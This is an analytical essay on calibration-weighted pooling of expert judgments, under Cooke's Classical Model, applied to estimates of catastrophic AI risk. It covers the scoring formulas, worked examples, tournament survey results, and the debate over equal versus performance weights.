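# Which AI Experts Calibration Weighting Would Empower, and Whether That Is Legitimate

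## How calibration weighting works and why it matters for AI risk

Calibration weighting, also called performance weighting, combines the judgments of several experts into a single estimate, called the pool. The organisers first ask every expert a set of seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. They score the answers, then weight each expert's judgment on the target question, the one they want answered, in proportion to that expert's score. The obvious alternative is equal weighting, which counts every expert's judgment the same regardless of test score.

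The method has long been used in fields where data are scarce and mistakes have serious consequences. Roger Cooke's *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016) lists 33 applications since 2006 alone, on subjects including volcanic eruptions, the spread of Asian carp into Lake Erie and the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models to estimate risks, counts performance weighting among the standard techniques in high-stakes fields.

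Estimates of AI risk also rely on expert judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes models of how large language models could contribute to harm, with experts providing a best guess and a confidence interval for the parameters. Someone then has to decide how to combine the answers. The choice may not matter much when experts disagree modestly. But informed people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the choice can then affect the result more than anything else in the exercise.

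In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups who disagreed about AI for the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The median forecast was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. If we treat each median as one expert's view, the pooled forecast is a weighted average of the two, so it can fall anywhere between them depending on the weights.

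| Weight on 0.12% | Weight on 20% | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 10% |
| 98% | 2% | about 0.5% |
| 2% | 98% | about 19.6% |

The last two pools differ by a factor of nearly forty, although both combine the same two opinions. A high estimate can also dominate the average even when it has little weight. In the middle row, the concerned expert has only 2% of the weight but supplies about three-quarters of the result, because 2% of 20% is 0.4 percentage points. Without that weight, the pool drops from 0.5% to 0.12%, so it matters whether a low-scoring expert gets a very small weight or none.

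The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than it would be on a random panel. But weights of 98% and 2% are realistic, and have occurred on panels in other fields because of how the scoring formula works.

### From answers to weights

The best-known version of calibration weighting is the Classical Model, which Cooke set out in 1991. Each seed question asks about a quantity. For example, a question might ask for the length, in hours of human work, of the longest software task that the best AI system will be able to finish reliably at the end of next year. The expert answers with three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An answer of 4, 10 and 30 hours means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure will be below 4, a 50% chance that it will be below 10, and a 95% chance that it will be below 30.

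The three numbers cut the range of possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should land in the lowest bin, 45% in the next, 45% in the one after that and 5% in the highest. The organisers count where the true values actually landed and compute

2N Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share for a bin (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05), s is the share that the organisers observed there, and the sum runs over the four bins. An empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they drift apart.

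To turn this number into a score, the organisers compare it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which it would roughly follow if the expert's probabilities were right and the questions were independent. (There are three degrees of freedom for four bins because any three shares determine the fourth.) The score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would, through bad luck alone, have a mismatch at least this large. Cooke calls it statistical accuracy, and it runs from 0 to 1. It is a p-value, but Cooke stresses that it is used here to measure how well the data support the expert's probabilities, not to reject a hypothesis.

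An expert whose ranges always contain the true value does not get the highest score for statistical accuracy. With ten seed questions, such an expert scores about 0.55 if five true values fall below the median and five above it. Well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss about once in ten questions, so a perfect record suggests that the ranges are a little too wide. Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that the best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, which goes to an expert who has one true value fall below the range and one above it.

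If statistical accuracy were the only measure, cautious people could score well by giving enormous ranges in the right proportions. The second ingredient, informativeness, measures how far an expert's ranges depart from a uniform distribution over a broad interval. The organisers build that interval to include every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually extend it by a further 10% on each side. For each question they then compute Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the interval that a bin covers, and they average over the questions. Hanea and Nane calculate that, on a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 gets 1.21, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55. The true value has almost no effect on this score, so anyone can get a high one by squeezing the three numbers together, which is why the method never uses informativeness alone.

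The final weight is a product:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness, if statistical accuracy is at or above the cut-off; otherwise zero.

Cooke included the cut-off because he wanted a rule under which experts do best in the long run by stating what they really believe, and he could prove this only for a rule that gives no weight to experts below some level of accuracy. The proof doesn't determine that level, so in the standard procedure the organisers try each possible cut-off. They start with everyone, drop the worst scorer, then the next worst, and so on, scoring each resulting pool on the same seed questions as if it were a single expert. They keep the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and informativeness. Analysts call the resulting weights optimised. Organisers can also skip this step and keep everyone, weighting each expert in proportion to their own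 product of accuracy and informativeness.

The Classical Model is a poor fit for yes-or-no questions such as "will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?", because it uses experts' quantiles for uncertain quantities, whereas here each expert gives a single probability. These probabilities can be averaged with weights, as in the table above, but the weights would come from a different kind of task. Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, since skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another, and they advise against mixing quantities and yes-or-no events in a single study. In 1991 Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but few people have used it, and it needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores. An organiser could instead rephrase the target as a quantity, such as the number of deaths AI causes by some date,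 but experts would then have to give quantiles for a number that is most likely small, with a slight chance of being in the billions.

### Two experts and ten questions

Suppose that two people each answer ten seed questions about AI progress, and that the answers then come in.

| | Lowest bin | Below median | Above median | Highest bin | Statistic | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
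| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 |

For A, the observed shares are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the statistic is

20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 20 × (0.0527 − 0.0471 + 0.0693) = 1.50.

A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 1.50 about 68% of the time, so A's record looks like ordinary luck. B had a harder time. Events outran B's ranges on four questions out of ten, where the expected number is a half. The statistic is

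20 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05)] = 20 × (−0.1622 − 0.0471 + 0.8318) = 12.45,

and a chi-square variable gets that high only about six times in a thousand. Nearly all of the damage comes from the last term, the four answers in a bin that should have been almost empty.

If B is twice as informative as A, the products are 0.68 for A and 0.012 for B, so B gets 1.7% of the weight. With a cut-off at the conventional 0.05, B would get none.

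Narrower ranges could not have given B as much weight as A, because B would have to be more than a hundred times as informative, and informativeness doesn't vary that much. Among 322 experts in older studies, Hanea and Nane found informativeness scores between 0.25 and 3.81, a factor of about fifteen. (Scores from different studies are only loosely comparable.) Even an advantage of that size would give B no more than about 12% of the weight. Cooke describes statistical accuracy as a "fast" function and informativeness as a "slow" one, and he intends this because narrow ranges around wrong answers are overconfidence. Informativeness mostly determines the ranking among experts whose accuracy is similar.

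Because statistical accuracy is a fast function, small changes in the results can also shift the weights a lot. If one of B's four overruns had landed just inside the 95% mark, B's answers would have split 0, 2, 5, 3, and B's statistical accuracy would have risen to about 0.036. With B still twice as informative, its share would have gone from under 2% to more than 9%. Moving a second overrun inside the mark would have raised the share to about 27%, and a couple of benchmark results arriving a month later than they did could be enough to cause that.

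The formula also treats B's four overruns as independent evidence. If they all came from one unexpected burst of AI progress, B arguably made one mistake and was penalized for it four times. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, finds that when seed questions share a common cause like this, the standard score can mark down experts whose probabilities are sound.

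Luck still affects the scores when the questions are independent. Because statistical accuracy is a p-value, the scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Two equally good experts can score 0.9 and 0.3, and the first then gets three times the weight of the second. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that on four of them one expert's median is exactly the true value. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane conclude that any score above a threshold such as 0.05 is good and that differences among good scores mean little. That is sensible advice for reading the scores, but the weights are still proportional to them.

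### Where the weight ends up

In the two-person example, nearly all the weight went to one expert. Under optimised weights, it mostly stays concentrated in bigger panels too.

Calleo ran simulations with eight artificial experts and twenty seed questions, repeating each setting 400 times. Calleo measured how evenly the weight was spread by the effective number of experts, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. This number is 8 when eight experts have equal weights, about 1.2 when two experts split the weight 90–10, and 1 when one expert has all of it. With optimised weights, it averaged between roughly 1.2 and 1.5 in nearly every setting. In one version of the simulation, half of the experts had faulty probabilities, so some concentration was appropriate. In the other, six of the eight were well calibrated, yet the weight was, if anything, more concentrated. Weight concentrates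 even among good experts because the pool often scores best with only one of them left in it. Without the optimising step, the effective number rose to between 2.8 and 4.6, still well below 8.

Real panels look much the same. Calleo re-analysed 45 published studies with 453 experts and found that the Classical Model typically puts the weight on the one or two people with the best statistical accuracy. This is partly because most experts do badly on the test. Three-quarters of the 453 scored below 0.05, which leaves two or three people above that mark in an average panel of ten. Hanea and Nane report nearly the same share, 73%, for their 322 experts. In the ice-sheet study in *Nature Climate Change*, the optimised weights went to just two panel members.

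The expert who gets the most weight may still have scored badly. In a study of political violence that Calleo re-analysed, all fifteen experts who had answered every question scored below 0.001, which is very poor, yet the optimised procedure gave 98.2% of the weight to the best of them. In a study of oil markets and economic growth, one of six experts received all the weight with a score of 0.011. The 98% in the opening table is therefore a fair illustration of how this method can let one person dominate.

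Cooke argues that experts given zero weight haven't been "rejected", because the answers of the smaller group that remains already contain their input. Hanea and Nane add that these experts still help set the range over which everyone's distribution extends, and that removing them entirely can make the pool worse. Both points have some force when panel members hold overlapping views, as volcanologists who study the same mountain might, but much less when the subject is AI risk. If the one remaining expert says 0.1% and an expert with zero weight says 30%, it is hard to see how the first answer already contains the second.

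### Four kinds of AI expert

Nobody has a track record on the target question itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that calibration is difficult for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, because even experts on AI systems have no past successes or failures at predicting it. Seed questions therefore have to substitute for the missing record. Four kinds of people have a plausible claim to sit on the panel, each for a different reason.

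Organisers choose generalist forecasters for their accuracy on varied world events such as elections, wars and inflation figures. Those who ranked near the top in forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters. Generalists may know little about neural networks. Their claim to expertise is that they have made many numerical forecasts, seen the results and done well. Seed questions measure something close to this skill, which gives generalists an advantage.

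Trend extrapolators forecast AI mainly by extending measured trends in benchmark scores, computing power or company revenue. A typical one might plot the length of software task that AI systems can complete against the date, fit a line and read off next year's value. Surveys seldom give them their own category. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Any of these experts or the superforecasters might be a trend extrapolator.

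Machine-learning engineers base their claim on building or researching AI systems. The largest source of evidence on their views is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the survey's risk question that asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, so a calibration test that selected only one or two researchers could produce almost any answer.

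Risk theorists base their estimates mainly on arguments about what advanced AI would be like. Many expect a sudden jump in capability, for example when AI systems become good enough to improve themselves. Their estimates tend to be high. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known people, including more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures give only a rough idea of where theorists stand, because they come from different occasions, some lack a time frame, and some refer to extinction while others include lesser disasters.

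Real people can belong to more than one of these kinds. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate in the same collection is 10–20%, did much of the early work on neural networks and now argues in public about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. An engineer at an AI company may fit trend lines all day, and a superforecaster may have read all the theorists and agree with half of them. The kinds are useful for thinking about where a claim to expertise comes from, but much less useful for predicting what a particular person will say.

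The Classical Model weights individual experts, not groups. Generalist forecasters could do better than risk theorists on average, but a theorist could still have the best single score and would then take most of the weight under the optimised procedure. The number of each kind of expert on the panel also matters. If a panel has ten generalists and two theorists, all equally well calibrated, luck decides who comes first, and it will be a generalist about ten times in twelve. Whoever chooses the panel therefore partly determines which kind of expert will dominate.

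### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the first large attempt to compare two of these groups. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields. They forecast in four stages, first alone and then in teams, revising their numbers and writing down their reasons. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and good written arguments.

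Forecasts about the year 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts on AI. "Catastrophe" here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

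| AI risk by 2100 (median) | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, top fifth by reciprocal score | 1.82% | 3% |
| Extinction, top fifth by reciprocal score | 0.088% | 0.24% |

People usually quote the first two rows. The AI experts put the risk of catastrophe almost six times as high as the superforecasters did, and the risk of extinction about eight times as high. These gaps are large, but far smaller than the factor of more than 150 between the two groups in 2023. Weighting the two medians equally would give a pooled estimate of about 1.7% for extinction. Putting 98% of the weight on the superforecasters would give about 0.4%, and putting 98% on the AI experts would give about 2.9%.

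The last two rows are more relevant to weighting because they show what happens when organisers keep only the people who did best on a test. Among the AI experts, the median for extinction falls from 3% to 0.24%, which is below the median for all superforecasters. A policymaker who saw only the top scorers' forecasts would conclude that both groups thought extinction very unlikely.

That conclusion may not be justified. The top fifth of AI experts consisted of five people, and reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what others think rather than what will happen. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and that alone could explain their advantage. Seed questions with real answers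 would avoid this problem. On the tournament's 38 short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups performed about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The groups' forecasts have changed since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June 2026 that used the same threshold for catastrophe, the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This time the organisers asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI advances before 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One assumption about the next few years can therefore change the median expert's forecast fivefold, which is nearly as much as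 the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on catastrophe in 2022.

Superforecasters are no longer reliably more sceptical than experts. In the same survey, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in a LEAP survey a few weeks earlier, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050. Giving superforecasters more weight would probably have lowered the pooled forecast in 2022, but in 2026 it would raise it on at least some questions.

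## The case for letting measured accuracy decide

Cooke and his colleagues observe that somebody always selects the experts. A government that convenes ten scientists gives everyone else a weight of zero, and a minister who phones one trusted adviser gives that adviser all the weight. These choices usually rest on reputation. Colson and Cooke (2018) point out in *Expert Elicitation* that high-level committees ask the public to trust their members' credentials. Such committees seldom offer a record of accurate predictions. Organisers who test experts' accuracy are still selecting, but outsiders can see how they chose and check whether the method worked.

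The 1975 Rasmussen report on the safety of American nuclear reactors shows what can go wrong without a clear rule for using experts' estimates. The report published every expert's raw numbers, which exposed very large disagreements. It then chose the figures for its own analysis in what Cooke (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, calls a "rather inscrutable fashion".

Another common way of handling disagreement is to keep experts talking until they agree. Willy Aspinall, a risk consultant and professor at Bristol University, wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that forcing a consensus can be counterproductive in complex situations, and that it is better to quantify the uncertainty and build it into the decision (Resources, *The Cooke Method: A Route to More Reliable Expert Advice*). He recommended Cooke's method. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019)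 describes the method as a key aid to decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

### How well reputation predicts accuracy

If well-regarded experts were reliably more accurate, testing them would add little. Burgman, McBride and colleagues checked this in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). Their six workshops included 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, ranging from novices to people with decades of experience. Participants rated their own and one another's expertise from 0 to 10, then answered five to ten factual questions from their field.

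People agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings ran from 0.68 to 0.94, and it was high even in groups where most people knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience in every workshop. But they said little about who would answer well. The correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the group discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. (A negative figure means that the esteemed people did better.)

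None of these correlations was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect any but a fairly strong correlation. Nine of the twelve were negative, so reputation may carry a little information.

Studies of other groups have mostly found the same. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people made forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Age, title and employer made no clear difference to their accuracy, although those who had published were somewhat better calibrated. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people forecast which scientific findings would replicate. The study found no link between their accuracy and their education, publications or experience, but a moderate one with numeracy. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*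 found that researchers were more optimistic about studies in their own specialty but judged them no more accurately. Some credentials do help, as in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, where people with a relevant formal qualification diagnosed wounds significantly better, though years of work made no significant difference.

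This research weakens the presumption that famous AI researchers forecast well, though it can't show that they forecast badly, because none of it concerned forecasts about AI. Fame would also give organisers little help in choosing between estimates, since Hinton and Yudkowsky are both famous and their estimates are far apart. Weighting people by citations instead would favour academic machine-learning researchers over forecasters and trend extrapolators who publish little, and Colson and Cooke report that citation-based weights can produce pools with "unacceptably low" statistical accuracy.

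In each workshop, the plain group average, taken after discussion, did about as well as the most highly regarded person, or better. Supporters of calibration weighting can cite this as a reason not to defer to reputation, but it is just as much a reason to weight everyone equally.

### Agreeing to the method before seeing the result

Cooke wants the parties to reach a "rational consensus," a term he took from a 1981 book by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. In the book, participants assign weights to one another and the group's probabilities settle into an equilibrium. Cooke thought this procedure was neither scientific nor practical, because busy experts won't travel long distances to assign each other weights. In his version, experts commit in advance to the result the method produces.

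The method must meet four conditions to deserve that commitment. Scrutability, which Cooke also calls traceability, means that others can see and reproduce every step of the calculation. Fairness means that nobody judges the experts before the test. Neutrality means that the scoring rule gives experts no reason to misstate their beliefs. Empirical control means that observations can show the experts' probabilities to be wrong. Cooke considers this last condition the most consequential and links it to Karl Popper's idea that scientific claims must be falsifiable. He describes the four conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a scientific method.

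Hemming, Hanea and colleagues explain in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that the parties usually agree to use whichever pool scores best on the seed questions, and that the equally weighted pool is one of the candidates. The commitment therefore doesn't guarantee that performance weighting will win. Hemming and colleagues add that seed questions give the result a sense of legitimacy by providing evidence that the people with influence know something about the subject and can express their uncertainty.

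Experts who join don't have to adopt the pooled figure as their own belief. A risk theorist could still think the chance of catastrophe is 90% while accepting that the panel will report 3%. But anyone who withdraws after seeing the result has to show that the organisers violated one of the conditions, or that the conditions need improving. This requirement is probably the most attractive part of the proposal for a field like AI risk, where people can easily find fault with any procedure once they know its result.

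The scoring rule is not fully neutral, though, because it rewards honesty only on the questions that the organisers score. An expert could answer the seed questions carefully, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate on the target question. Cooke says that such gaming is possible in theory but would be easy to spot, and that in all his applications he and his colleagues suspected only one expert of letting business interests affect the answers. An AI panel would probably include several people who work for AI companies and others who campaign about AI's dangers.

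### Results on held-out questions

The defenders' main evidence is a database of professional studies. By March 2015 it covered 320 experts in 33 studies conducted since 2006. Only 87 of the experts passed the 0.05 mark for statistical accuracy, more than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the database to 49 studies and 516 experts, of whom 133 passed.

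These were established professionals answering questions about their own fields, so the failure rate is a strong argument against taking experts' probabilities on trust. Even so, about four in five of the original 33 studies had at least one good performer, with a score above 0.05, and roughly two-thirds had two or more.

Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same questions used to set the weights, but any set of weights tends to look good on the questions that produced it. A fairer check is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the pool on the others. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used about 80% of the questions to set the weights. In a study with ten seed questions, they set the weights with eight, scored the pool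 on the other two, repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight, and averaged the results. They scored the equally weighted pool on the same held-out questions.

Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. In the larger database it won in 42 of 49, which would occur by chance about once in five million times. (The 49 include the original 33, so the second result is not an independent confirmation of the first.)

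The size of the advantage varied a lot. In the 2017 analysis, the performance-weighted pool scored about 7.5 times as high as its rival in a study of flight-crew errors, but less than half as high in a study of surgical procedures. The typical ratio across the 49 studies was 1.6. It was 2.1 when the panel's best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5 and 1.2 otherwise, so testing helps little when nobody on the panel is well calibrated.

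"Winning" here means scoring higher on the product of statistical accuracy and informativeness, the Classical Model's own criterion. On statistical accuracy alone, the equally weighted pools did better on held-out questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for the performance-weighted pools. Colson and Cooke consider gaps of that size small, since scores within a panel typically vary by several orders of magnitude. The performance-weighted pools compensated by being about twice as informative. Doubling informativeness corresponds roughly to halving the width of the ranges (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*).

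An engineer planning flood defences might accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for ranges half as wide. The benefit is less clear for someone who wants the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, because a single probability has no range to narrow.

Cross-validation also supports the method in general more than the weights on any particular panel. One study in the database asked 20 experts about future sea-level rise and used 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise validates performance weighting, "but not a specific [performance-weighted] combination". If two of those experts had been an AI sceptic and a risk theorist,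 the choice of three questions could have moved the pooled estimate by a factor of a hundred.

Cross-validation has not always shown a clear advantage for performance weighting. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time from 14 earlier studies, and performance weighting won in only nine, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that this design is biased. Suppose that one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and the coin then lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. But if an analyst removes one tail, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. The bias is real in this example, although removing one result changes the weights most when the record is evenly split, as it is here.

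### What the percentage improvements compare

Cooke and colleagues also asked whether performance weighting gives better single-number predictions. They report improvements of 58%, 43% and 29%, all measured against the same weak baseline, the plain average of the experts' medians. The 58% is therefore not the gain from replacing equal weights with performance weights.

A stronger way to use equal weights than averaging the experts' medians is to pool their whole distributions and take the median of the pool. If two experts have medians of 1 and 9 and similarly skewed distributions, averaging the medians gives 5, while the median of the pool can be 3.

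| Prediction | Reported improvement | Typical error (baseline = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average of medians | baseline | 100 |
| Median of equally weighted pool | 29% | 78 |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 43% | 70 |
| Median of performance-weighted pool | 58% | 63 |

The percentages are ratios of errors, so "58%" means the baseline's error was 1.58 times as large. The right-hand column converts them into the size of the typical error. Against the better equally weighted method, performance weighting cuts the error from 78 to 63, or by a little under a fifth. That is still useful, but much less impressive than 58%. Cooke and colleagues also don't describe holding out any questions for this comparison, so the figures probably overstate the benefit of performance weighting.

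Tests on held-out questions also provide some evidence. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from reshuffling the questions in 62 studies, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent tests.

### Whether the differences are only luck

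Critics of performance weighting, including Bolger and Rowe, argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, as Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. An expert may rank first because of a good day or a lucky set of questions. Cooke and colleagues call the strongest version of this idea the random expert hypothesis and found a way to test it.

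Suppose 15 people have each answered ten questions, and an analyst wants to know whether the differences in their scores are only luck. The analyst can randomly reassign the 15 answers to each question, so that each "scrambled expert" has a mixture of different people's answers, and then score the scrambled experts as usual. If the original differences were only luck, the real panel should look like a typical scrambled one. If some people really are better, scrambling should destroy their advantage, because it mixes their good answers with other people's bad ones.

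Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 42 panels, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was above the median of the scrambled versions. In 20, it was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such cases. In a test using the results from all 49 panels, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance was a few in a trillion. Cooke repeated the analysis in 2022 with 58 studies and 615 experts and got much the same result.

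This is good evidence that experts in general differ in accuracy by more than luck would explain, but it is weaker evidence about any one panel. Cooke estimates that the differences could be due to chance alone in a fifth to a quarter of the studies. He also says that ten seed questions can reveal only large differences in accuracy.

He offers an option that deals with this limitation better than the optimised weights do. Organisers can fix the cut-off in advance at 0.05 or 0.01 and spread the weight over everyone who passes. On an AI panel, that would exclude the worst-calibrated people without letting whoever happened to score highest determine the result.

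Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that equal weighting assumes the random expert hypothesis, so anyone who rejects the hypothesis must also reject equal weighting. That doesn't follow, because people can believe that experts differ and still prefer equal weights if they think a short test measures the differences too poorly to be worth using.

On an AI panel, a shared cause could also look like skill in the scrambling test. Someone who expects rapid progress will tend to give high answers to every seed question about next year's AI systems. If progress is rapid, that person will look consistently good, and scrambling will break up the pattern. The test would then find a real difference between experts, but that difference might come from one correct belief about one year.

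### Seed questions and the questions that matter

In virtually every application, Cooke hears the objection that skill on the seed questions may not carry over to the target. He calls this a "bald assumption" and asks whether you would give two experts equal weight on the target if one was accurate and informative on the seeds and the other was massively overconfident.

Most people would say no, and Cooke is right that this concedes something, because if the seeds were uninformative, we would have no reason to prefer the first expert. But it commits us only to giving the first expert more weight. It doesn't settle whether that should be twice as much or sixty times as much, and sixty is about the ratio the formula gave experts A and B earlier.

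The defenders also try to choose seed questions that closely resemble the target questions. Colson and Cooke describe a study of how invasive species had affected the American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006, including the commercial fish catch and the costs to water users, before the official figures came out. The 41 target questions asked what the same quantities would be in 2025, and what they would have been in both years if ships had never brought in the invasive species. Nobody will ever observe the lakes without those species, but estimating what they would have been like draws on the same knowledge.

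Two of the nine experts received all the weight, and the central estimates barely changed. The main effect was to narrow the ranges, which were on average 34% wider in the equally weighted pool. Calibration weighting is fairly easy to accept when it changes the central estimates so little. With AI risk, the seed questions are further from the target questions, and the weights can change the central estimate enormously.

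Colson and Cooke, who defend calibration weighting, advise against using general-knowledge seed questions, such as the population of Venice, because an expert's performance on them doesn't predict performance on questions in the expert's field. They also warn that people will reject the weights if they don't believe the seed questions are a good indicator of skill on the target questions. So both sides agree that accuracy on seed questions sometimes fails to transfer to the target questions, but they disagree about how similar the two have to be.

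Cross-validation can show that skill carries over from some seed questions to others, but not that it carries over to the targets, because the held-out questions are also seeds. The organisers chose them from the same field, in the same format, and with answers they already had or would soon get. Testing whether skill carries over to the targets requires knowing the targets' true values, and this has rarely been possible. Colson and Cooke report that analysts later observed those values in only two of the 45 studies in the original database, and in none of the 33 that followed.

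An AI panel could easily pass cross-validation without answering the main question, which is whether its highest-weighted experts are better than the rest at judging the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Suppose the organisers set the weights with eight questions about next year's benchmark scores and company revenues, and the resulting pool does well on two more. They would have learned only that people who are good at forecasting some parts of the AI industry over the next year are also good at forecasting other parts.

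## The case for equal weights, or for not combining experts at all

Critics of calibration weighting disagree about what organisers should do instead. Some would still pool experts' estimates but give every expert equal weight. The risk analyst M. Granger Morgan doubts that anyone should pool estimates when experts disagree about how the world works. His doubt applies to equal weighting too, since it also pools estimates.

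### Why the plain average is hard to beat

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, published in *Risk Analysis*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring any significant benefit. Their argument rests on the difficulty of measuring which experts are better, not on a claim that all are equally good. A useful measure has to give similar results when repeated and capture the kind of expertise that the target question calls for. Cooke's own experience supports the concern about repeatability. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) reported that with ten seed questions, removing one often changes the statistical accuracy of the performance-weighted pool by a factor of two or three.

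An example shows why noisy weights can do harm. Suppose two experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors are independent, and each expert is as likely to guess too high as too low. One expert's typical error is 1 and the other's is 2.

| Weights | Typical error of the pool |
|---|---|
| 50% on each | 1.12 |
| 98% on the better expert | 0.98 |
| 98% on the worse expert | 1.96 |

The plain average does nearly as well as relying on the better expert, because the two errors partly cancel. Relying on the wrong expert is much worse. Measured by squared error, the 98–2 split only matches equal weights if the test picks the better expert nine times in ten. For an 80–20 split, the test has to be right only three times in four. So noisy scores are a strong objection to the lopsided weights the Classical Model tends to produce, and a weaker one to mild weights.

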